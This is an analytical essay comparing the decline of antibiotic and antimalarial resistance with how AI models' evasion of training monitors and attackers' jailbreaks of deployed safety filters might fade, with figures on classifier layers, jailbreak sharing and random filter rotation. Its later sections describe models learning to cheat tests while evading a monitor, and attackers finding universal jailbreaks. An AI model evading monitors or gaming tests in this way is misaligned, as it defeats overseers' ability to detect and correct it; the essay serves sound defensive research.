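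The most complete reversal happened in Malawi, which replaced the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993 with the combination drug sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. *Monitoring antimalarial drug resistance* reports that the genetic marker of chloroquine resistance fell from 85% of infections in the city of Blantyre in 1992 to 13% in 2000, and that researchers found none in 2001. In neighbouring Zambia, which still used chloroquine, 92% of infections carried the marker in 1999. *Return of chloroquine antimalarial efficacy in Malawi* (Laufer, Thesing and colleagues, 2006) describes a later trial in children, in which chloroquine failed in 1 of 80 and sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine failed in 71 of 87.

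| Place and drug | Change in use | Resistance before | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronoberg, trimethoprim | Down 85% for two years | Not given | Slightly lower |
| London, sulphonamides | Down about 98% nationally | 39.7% (1991) | 45.5% (2004) |
| Finland, macrolides | Down about 40% | 16.5% (1992) | 8.6% (1996) |
| Malawi, chloroquine | Replaced in 1993 | 85% (1992) | None found (2001) |
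| Denmark, avoparcin in chickens | Banned in 1995 | About 75% | 0% to 5% within a few years |
| China, colistin in pigs | Banned in 2017 | Nearly 50% (2015) | Under 5% (2018) |
| Vietnam, piperaquine for malaria | Replaced in 2020 | Over 80% | Near zero within 18 months |

The last three cases come from Pennings, who set out to collect successes and warns that failures may go unpublished, so we can't tell from the table how often withdrawal works. In China, resistance was already falling before the ban.

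Under the formula, Malawi's figures imply that the ratio of resistant to susceptible infections fell by about 40% a year. At that rate, a drop from 50% to 5% takes nearly six years. Piperaquine resistance disappeared far faster. Pennings attributes this to the resistance harming the parasite more, but that explanation is still tentative.

Rotating malaria drugs works only if resistance to each drug fades while it is out of use. *Monitoring antimalarial drug resistance* suggested rotation after Malawi's success, but resistance to another drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, has lasted longer there. Malawi replaced that drug in 2007, and *The effect of local variation in malaria transmission* reports that highly resistant parasites were still present five years later. Pennings offers two possible reasons: that this resistance does the parasite little harm, and that people still take the drug to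 prevent malaria.

Withdrawal can also work inside one patient. Doctors used to give women with HIV a single dose of the drug nevirapine to protect their babies during birth, and this often left resistant virus behind. The main resistance mutation became rare again within 6 to 12 months. According to Pennings, a combination containing a related drug was likely to fail in women who started it within six months of the dose, while those who started later did no worse than usual. But in a study of 60 volunteers who took ciprofloxacin for five days, most of the resistance that had spread among their gut bacteria during the course was still there after 70 days.

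### Why resistance stays after the drug has gone

Trimethoprim resistance seems to have survived in Kronoberg because it barely reduced the bacteria's fitness and because other drugs kept selecting for the same bacteria. One Health Trust (2010) summarises the experiment's main study as finding no detectable loss of fitness. Brolund and colleagues found that 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin, and 26% resisted nalidixic acid. Ampicillin use therefore favours trimethoprim resistance too, because the two resistances often occur in the same bacterium. Resistance genes on the same plasmid are linked even more tightly. In *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, Bean, Livermore and Hall examined 38 plasmids that carried the most common sulphonamide resistance gene. They likewise attribute its persistence to linked resistance, the lack of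 any loss of fitness and the ease with which the gene moves.

The harm a resistance mutation does to bacteria can also shrink over time, because a second, compensatory mutation can repair the damage and leave the resistance in place. In an experiment that MacLean and Vogwill describe, Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without streptomycin. They expected the resistance to disappear, but the bacteria became fitter and stayed resistant.

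An example with invented fitness values shows how a compensatory mutation makes resistance persist. Suppose a susceptible bacterium has a fitness of 1, a resistant one 0.90, and a resistant one with a compensatory mutation 0.98. The compensatory mutation is harmful without resistance, so a bacterium with only that mutation has a fitness of 0.93. A compensated bacterium that loses its resistance therefore drops from 0.98 to 0.93, and its descendants soon die out. Susceptible bacteria that survived the treatment can still outcompete the compensated ones, but their advantage is only 2%. The resistant share of the population then takes 146 generations to fall from 50% to 5%, compared with 28 without the compensatory mutation.

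Bacteria can quickly recover the growth rate they lost by becoming resistant, even while the drug is still in use. *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* describes 16 slow-growing resistant mutants, each grown in three separate lines at a high dose of the drug. After 100 generations, most had recovered some or all of their growth rate. One kind of resistance can also keep another from slowing growth. Nair, Andersson and Warsi (2024), in *Antibiotic resistance begets more resistance*, put 13 resistance plasmids from patients into one susceptible strain of *E. coli* and three resistant ones. Most of the plasmids slowed the susceptible strain's growth, but this effect disappeared in the resistant strains.

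Withdrawing a drug would hardly ever work if compensation were this easy everywhere, but MacLean and Vogwill argue that laboratory experiments make it look easier than it is. Most experiments begin with a single resistant bacterium and its offspring, so no susceptible competitors can displace them before a compensatory mutation arises. In 12 of 13 studies of bacteria from patients, the resistant bacteria were less fit than the susceptible ones found alongside them. Even in tuberculosis, where long treatment kills most susceptible bacteria, only about 30% of drug-resistant samples showed compensation.

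Malawi fits this argument well. The chloroquine-susceptible parasites that returned were genetically diverse, so they descended from many survivors rather than from one lucky mutation. Untreated people are in effect a refuge for such parasites, and *The return of chloroquine-susceptible Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Zambia* suggests that susceptibility returns fastest where transmission is high, because many infections there go untreated.

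A bacterial population can also lose resistance without reversing the mutation that caused it. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* describes bacteria that keep the original resistance mutation but acquire others that make it less harmful to them and also lower their resistance. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* reports that an exact reversal is most likely when new mutations are plentiful and other mutations have only partly offset the harm.

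Raymond sees this as a reason not to base policy on fitness costs, calling them "unreliable servants". Resistance may decline only to a low level, Raymond warns, and then spread again as soon as the drug is used again.

### Alternating drugs in the laboratory

Experimenters can switch drugs every day in a single bacterial population, far more often than hospitals do. Kim, Lieberman and Kishony (2014), in *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance*, did this with *Staphylococcus aureus* and three drugs that work in different ways, trimethoprim, neomycin and ciprofloxacin. They grew 120 populations for 22 days. Each day they placed every population in a row of wells with rising drug concentrations, waited 20 hours, and started the next day's row with bacteria from the strongest concentration that still allowed growth. Some populations received one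 drug, some received a mixture of two, and some received drugs that alternated daily.

The alternating populations were exposed to each drug on only 11 of the 22 days, so Kim and colleagues compared them with populations that had spent 11 days on one drug.

| Pair of drugs | Resistance that alternation slowed | Reduction in rate | Alternation compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim and neomycin | Trimethoprim | 41% | Worse |
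| Neomycin and ciprofloxacin | Ciprofloxacin | 54% | Better against ciprofloxacin resistance, worse against neomycin resistance |
| Trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin | Trimethoprim | 40% | No clear difference |

In every pair, alternating the drugs slowed resistance to only one of them. Resistance to the other rose as fast as it would have with that drug alone. The design also ensured that some bacteria always survived to start the next day's population, so the experiment could measure how fast resistance grew but not whether alternation would clear an infection.

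Collateral sensitivity, in which resistance to one drug makes bacteria more sensitive to another, explains most of the pattern. Kim and colleagues collected 40 to 44 new mutants resistant to each drug and tested them against the other two. Most trimethoprim-resistant mutants were unusually sensitive to ciprofloxacin, but ciprofloxacin-resistant mutants were not unusually sensitive to trimethoprim. Trimethoprim-resistant mutants were therefore at a disadvantage on ciprofloxacin days, which slowed the evolution of trimethoprim resistance but not ciprofloxacin resistance. The same reasoning matched the result in five of six cases.

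Experiments on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* support the same conclusion. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* (Roemhild and Schulenburg, 2019) reviews work in which switching drugs every 12 or 24 hours slowed resistance and drove more populations extinct, even though each dose was too weak to kill the bacteria on its own. With slower switching, resistance mutations have time to spread as they would under a single drug.

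Part of the effect was not genetic. Exposure to one antibiotic can leave bacteria temporarily more vulnerable to the next, which Roemhild and Schulenburg call negative hysteresis. In one experiment, sequences of three drugs chosen for this effect kept the bacteria susceptible. The bacteria adapted by losing the temporary vulnerability rather than by becoming resistant. Clinical evidence is limited. Roemhild and Schulenburg cite trials against *Helicobacter pylori* and one small, largely forgotten study in which sequential treatment cleared *Pseudomonas* from more patients with cystic fibrosis.

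### How repeatable collateral sensitivity is

The microbiologist Waclaw Szybalski proposed in the 1950s that doctors should follow each antibiotic with one that works especially well against bacteria resistant to the first. But bacteria can become resistant to the same drug through different mutations, which have different side effects. Compared with the original strain, mutants that Kim and colleagues selected with the same drug ranged from 2.8 times as resistant to a second drug to 5.7 times as sensitive. Roemhild and Schulenburg report that the direction of the effect can vary between species, and even between repeated runs that start from the same strain. Some pairings are more dependable. *Pseudomonas* that resists fluoroquinolones, the class that includes ciprofloxacin, is frequently more sensitive to two other classes. In one experiment, switching to ciprofloxacin made bacteria that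 had become resistant to piperacillin sensitive to it again.

Raymond expects little collateral sensitivity from resistance genes on plasmids, because these genes interfere less with the rest of the cell. Making one kind of resistance very harmful to its carrier may also just favour another kind that does less harm. Raymond knows of only one large insect-control programme that used the principle successfully, against the blackflies that spread river blindness.

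A more ambitious plan is to choose a sequence of drugs that pushes bacteria back to their earlier state. EvMed Review describes how Goulart, Barlow and colleagues measured the growth of bacteria with different combinations of four mutations in one resistance gene. They identified cycles of antibiotics in which each step back towards the original gene should give the bacteria an advantage. But when they modelled several antibiotics at fluctuating levels, they also found more than 15,000 routes to the most resistant version of the gene, so a poorly chosen order could speed up resistance instead of reversing it.

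### What would make evasion fade in a model

Evasion in a trained model could fade for similar reasons. It might make the model worse at its task, later training might overwrite it, or it might make misbehaviour easier for another check to catch. These parallels are inferences from antibiotic resistance.

The first case is evasion that lowers performance on the task. In a version of the earlier invented example, unflagged cheats pass the tests only 90% of the time, while flagged cheats always pass and honest attempts pass 60% of the time. After five updates with a penalty of 0.8, unflagged cheats make up 43% of answers and flagged ones 0.2%. Once the developer switches the penalty off, each update shrinks the ratio of unflagged to flagged cheats by a tenth, but each update under the penalty had multiplied it by 4.5. The ratio therefore takes about 71 updates without the penalty to return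 to its starting value. If unflagged cheats pass 99% of the time, it takes nearly 800.

The rest period does harm in the meantime. After five updates without the penalty, cheating has risen to 85% of answers, and the monitor would flag under 1% of it. Any visible cheating that returns still has to be trained away. Evasion would give way to honesty only if unflagged cheats earned less reward than honest answers. In this example, those cheats would have to fail the tests more than 40% of the time.

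Resting a check also works better early, before evasion becomes very common. Under Reflection AI's equation, very common behaviours change as slowly as very rare ones. With the same disadvantage, a behaviour that has reached 99% of answers would take about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that has reached 90%. Acting early also leaves less time for compensation. While evasion is rewarded, training also rewards any change that makes evasive answers better at the task, so the disadvantage that was supposed to remove evasion may have disappeared by the time the developer withdraws the check.

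Linked genes have a counterpart in AI training too. If the answers a monitor misses also tend to be shorter, and another part of the reward favours short answers, training will keep selecting the missed answers after the monitor is withdrawn.

Later training could remove evasion even without such a disadvantage. Neural networks often get worse at an earlier task when they train on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer can't count on forgetting to remove only evasion, because the same updates may erase honest habits too. Evasion may also survive if the new task uses different skills. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with cheating in general. A model that had learned to cheat stopped cheating on repaired tasks but kept cheating on new, unrepaired ones.

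A KL penalty more dependably pulls the model back toward the reference model. Once the monitor's penalty is removed, cheats that the monitor would and wouldn't have flagged should return to their ratio in the reference model, provided they earn the same reward.

Collateral sensitivity would help most. In the version where evasion doesn't lower a cheat's reward, 56% of answers are cheats after five updates against the first monitor. If the developer then switches to a monitor that flags half of all cheats at random, the average cheat earns 0.6, the same as an honest attempt, and cheating stays at 56%. But if the second monitor flagged 90% of the cheats that the first one misses, those cheats would earn an average of 0.28, and cheating would fall to about 3% within five updates. The bacterial experiments suggest that a developer should measure how many of these cheats the second monitor catches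 in several training runs before relying on it. Models from different runs may learn different ways to evade the first monitor, and the second monitor may catch only some of them.

### How to test it

A developer can first measure how much evading a check reduces a model's chance of earning the task reward. Doctors can seldom measure the equivalent effect of resistance on bacteria in a patient. The developer would train a small model against check A until hidden tests show that A misses most of the model's cheating, then compare how often the cheats A flags and the cheats it misses earn the task reward on the same problems. The developer can then use the formula to predict from that difference how quickly evasion would decline after A is withdrawn.

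The developer would then save the weights and continue from them in several ways:

- with A's penalty still on
- with no check in the reward
- with a different check, B, in the reward
- with no check but a strong KL penalty towards the model from before any training against A
- with training on unrelated tasks only

At intervals, the developer would use the hidden tests to identify cheats and score them with A, without letting those scores affect the reward. With about 400 cheats per measurement, the margin of error on A's detection rate is at most five percentage points. If A is a probe, the developer would also have to fit a new one each time, in case the model's activations have drifted.

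The last step is to put A back into the reward, count the updates until it again misses most cheating, and compare that count with the count for a model that has never trained against A. Suppose A's detection rate recovers to 90% during the rest period, but the model learns to evade it again in two updates, where the untrained model needs ten. The evasion would then have only become rare, as resistance does when it lingers after a drug is withdrawn, and the rest would have helped the developer very little.

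## Filters on deployed models, where people do the adapting

A developer can repeat a training run with and without a check, but can't repeat a public release. After release, people who want forbidden help from a model adapt their requests to its filters. These people are a real population, so deployment resembles the spread of resistance between patients more closely than a single training run does. Researchers who study filters usually compare them with antivirus software or spam filters, so the parallels with medicine are again inferences.

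### Attackers who copy what works

A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules on most harmful requests in some field, so one person can find it and many others can reuse it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) drew partly on a website where people posted universal jailbreaks during 2023. Other users voted them up if they worked and down if they failed, and the site showed the most popular ones first.

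Sharing jailbreaks is something like gene transfer, because a person who copies a jailbreak doesn't have to search for one, just as a bacterium that picks up a plasmid doesn't have to wait for a mutation. People are more selective than bacteria, though, because they test and rank jailbreaks before passing them on. They also share them in places that developers can read. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but that the techniques behind those prompts often carry over to new ones.

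Even rare successful attacks matter when people can copy them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter in which testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If members of the public were equally skilled, a million attempts would turn up about five. Sharing could let everyone who reads the right forum use these weaknesses, rather than just the five people who found them.

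### What layered filters block, and what they cost

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. In the first version, one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, although people found one universal jailbreak when the company offered rewards for breaking the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 extra refusals.

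Timm and colleagues date the first use of these filters to May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's layered defences to July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines them.

Further testing exposed two broad kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's first version. Anthropic responded by changing the design as well as the training. A single "exchange" classifier evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic then added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, and later replaced that first stage with a probe. In the final version, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger exchange classifier. A weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block.

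| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

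A serious weakness here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The final version clearly saves computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in protection is less certain, because testers found so few weaknesses. At the first version's rate, we would expect them to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The testing programme found none for the two-classifier version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

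Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer tests, so the new architecture probably accounts for little of that drop. The final version would refuse about 500 of every million requests.

The sequence keeps refusals low because the probe's false alarms only trigger a second check, and fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it flags end in a refusal. But unlike in a true combination of checks, the second classifier never examines what the probe lets through and cannot make up for its misses, so developers have to make the probe very sensitive. The two stages do complement each other on the exchanges that both examine. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

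### Retraining on new attacks

A filter that is never updated misses more jailbreaks over time. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then let a detector retrain itself every week. It labelled the new prompts and added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. It did as well as a detector that received human labels for every earlier prompt.

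Self-labelling seems to have worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly, even though you usually can't tell from a check's own verdicts what it misses. The detector could recognise a slightly altered version of an old attack and learn from it before the next alteration appeared. If an attack is completely new, the detector may label it harmless and then learn that mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design prompts to get past it. Attackers who did would probably make self-labelling less reliable, much as training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable.

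Their second method tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions known to be harmful, which is close to a susceptibility test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the self-trained detector missed, so it could help human analysts find examples for retraining.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017, first published 2014) contrast a reactive arms race, in which designers retrain on attacks they have observed, with a proactive one, in which they simulate likely attacks before release. They argue that the proactive approach should make a classifier last longer and need fewer updates, because attackers have to work harder for each success, but they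 did not measure how much longer. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a newsletter from FAR.AI, describes AI companies patching weaknesses that outside testers had found before deployment.

Developers can make such repairs quickly because they can retrain a filter without retraining the model it protects.

### How long a new attack goes unnoticed

The delay before retraining starts matters more when attackers share jailbreaks. Suppose one person finds a jailbreak and the number of people using it doubles every week. If the developer blocks it after four weeks, 16 people will be using it by then, compared with 256 after eight weeks.

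Watching for changes in the filter's scores can shorten the delay. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest scores with those from a normal period. It correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs. With a window of 100 inputs, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the change.

The test made such fast detection easy because the stream of requests changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A new jailbreak might account for only a handful of requests among millions. A jailbreak that gets past a filter also receives a score like that of a harmless request, so it may barely change the overall pattern. The monitor's false alarms rose 5.4-fold on more varied traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

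One advantage developers have over attackers is that they can examine failed attempts, while attackers mostly hear about the attempts that other people choose to share. A burst of blocked variations on one idea could warn a developer before any of them succeeds. None of these studies measures how much warning this gives.

### Why an unpredictable filter can help

People may learn the schedule for rotating filters and wait for one they know how to beat. Choosing filters at random therefore has an advantage that mixing drugs in a hospital lacks, since bacteria can't anticipate which antibiotic will be used next.

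Suppose an attack always gets past filter A and never past filter B. If the developer alternates them weekly and attackers know the schedule, they can use the attack in A's weeks, and it will work every time. If the developer picks a filter at random for each exchange, the attack works half the time. An attacker who needs five unblocked exchanges in a row then succeeds in one attempt in 32, or about 3%. Running both filters on every exchange would stop the attack but take more compute.

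The benefit of random choice depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If attackers can try again freely, random choice only slows them down. But if a blocked request can lead to a suspended account or a human review, 31 of every 32 attempts carry that risk. Random choice also confuses attackers who share their results, because the same prompt works for one person and fails for another.

In an older test, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, studied malware detectors that read a processor's counts of low-level events. An attacker who can observe a fixed detector's decisions may be able to build a copy of it and use the copy to plan an attack. The researchers therefore switched at random between two detectors that used different counts. The table shows precision, the share of flagged programs that were malware.

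| Type of detector | No attack | Attack on a fixed detector | Attack with random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 74% | 54% | 72% |
| Neural network | 72% | 51% | 73% |

Switching restored nearly all the lost precision, but unpredictability may not be the reason. The attack targeted the original detector, and the two replacements used partly different information, so either might have done well without any switching. Neither was tested alone in this comparison, which used only 50 malware programs. Kuruvila and colleagues calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the exact set of detectors in use, but an attacker only needs malware that gets past them.

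Leong tested rotation in language models by changing secret factual questions rather than filters. Each session contained a new question with a known answer, and a wrong or missing answer was meant to reveal that an attacker had interfered with the model. The test covered 1,950 sessions with three models, and the 400 clean sessions produced one false alarm. But under one type of attack, evasive replies avoided an alarm in all 150 sessions with GPT-5.1 and in 80 of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

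The fault lay in the scoring, which passed almost any reply that was not empty or a refusal. Leong draws no conclusion about rotating filters, and describes rotating a second classifier to limit attackers' knowledge as untested. The study does suggest a limit on unpredictability. Simple rules recognised 38% to 60% of the secret questions because the questions kept the same general form when they changed.

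In another of Leong's experiments, when an attack fooled one classifier, a second classifier that the attack hadn't targeted still flagged 37 of 49 prompts. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, the attack targeted both and got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged. The numbers are small and the two tests used different classifiers, but the results suggest that a second filter offers less protection once attackers can plan for it, so it helps to keep them from learning about it.

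### Strong and weak filters side by side

Attackers can also choose which developer's model to attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the newest public models from four developers. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

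| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for random search by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. The true number of successful attacks may be higher, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a validation sample. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more effective against strong defences. The two zeros therefore show that these models resist common, fixed attacks, but not how they would do against a determined expert.

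Protection can also improve in one field but not in others. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

A weak filter might give attackers somewhere to practise, as one-toxin crops let insects become resistant to one toxin at a time. FAR.AI's results are some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on every model, and the hundreds that worked reliably on Grok or Gemini did not work reliably on Claude or GPT. Practice could still help attackers who adapt what they learn. Some techniques raised success rates on both weaker models in every field, which resembles cross-resistance, while others helped only on certain models or in certain fields.

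The more immediate problem is that an attacker may not need the well-protected model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that people whom one model refuses will probably try several, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected capable model they can reach. Unlike a pathogen, which can't seek out a hospital with worse drugs, an attacker can switch models, so one developer's excellent filter may protect its own product but do little to prevent the harm.

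Having every developer use the same filter, even an excellent one, would be like treating every patient with one drug. Suppose ten products each receive 20,000 attacks a month, and attackers find one reusable jailbreak per 200,000 attempts. They will find about one a month whether the products share a filter or use ten unrelated ones of equal strength. With the shared filter, each jailbreak works on all ten products instead of one.

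Unlike a shared drug, a shared filter also lets its owner learn from attacks on all ten products and protect them all with one repair. Sharing is therefore safer if repairs spread faster than jailbreaks, and more dangerous otherwise. Developers could keep some of the benefits of both shared and separate filters by sharing examples of new attacks and training different filters on them.

### Measuring how long filters last

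To compare update policies, researchers could recruit many separate groups of testers, each with its own private forum, and assign each group at random to a policy:

- a filter that never changes
- retraining every month
- retraining after each successful attack that the developer notices
- a random choice among several filters

They would record how long each group took to find its first universal jailbreak, how quickly the attack spread within the group and how long the developer took to notice it. All the policies would need the same rate of false refusals, since a stricter filter would last longer under any policy. The experiment has to compare groups rather than individuals because one person's discovery helps everyone on the same forum.

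Such an experiment would work only with fairly weak filters. If one policy doubled the average time before the first success, researchers would need about 65 groups to succeed across the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the rate for Anthropic's final version, which includes serious weaknesses as well as universal jailbreaks, 65 successes would take about 13 million attempts.

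Developers of stronger filters could use their own records. Once they learn of a jailbreak, they can search stored traffic for its first appearance, then publish that date with the dates when they released the filter, noticed the jailbreak and fixed it. Comparing these records between companies would be harder, because the companies that update their filters most often may also attract the most skilled attackers.
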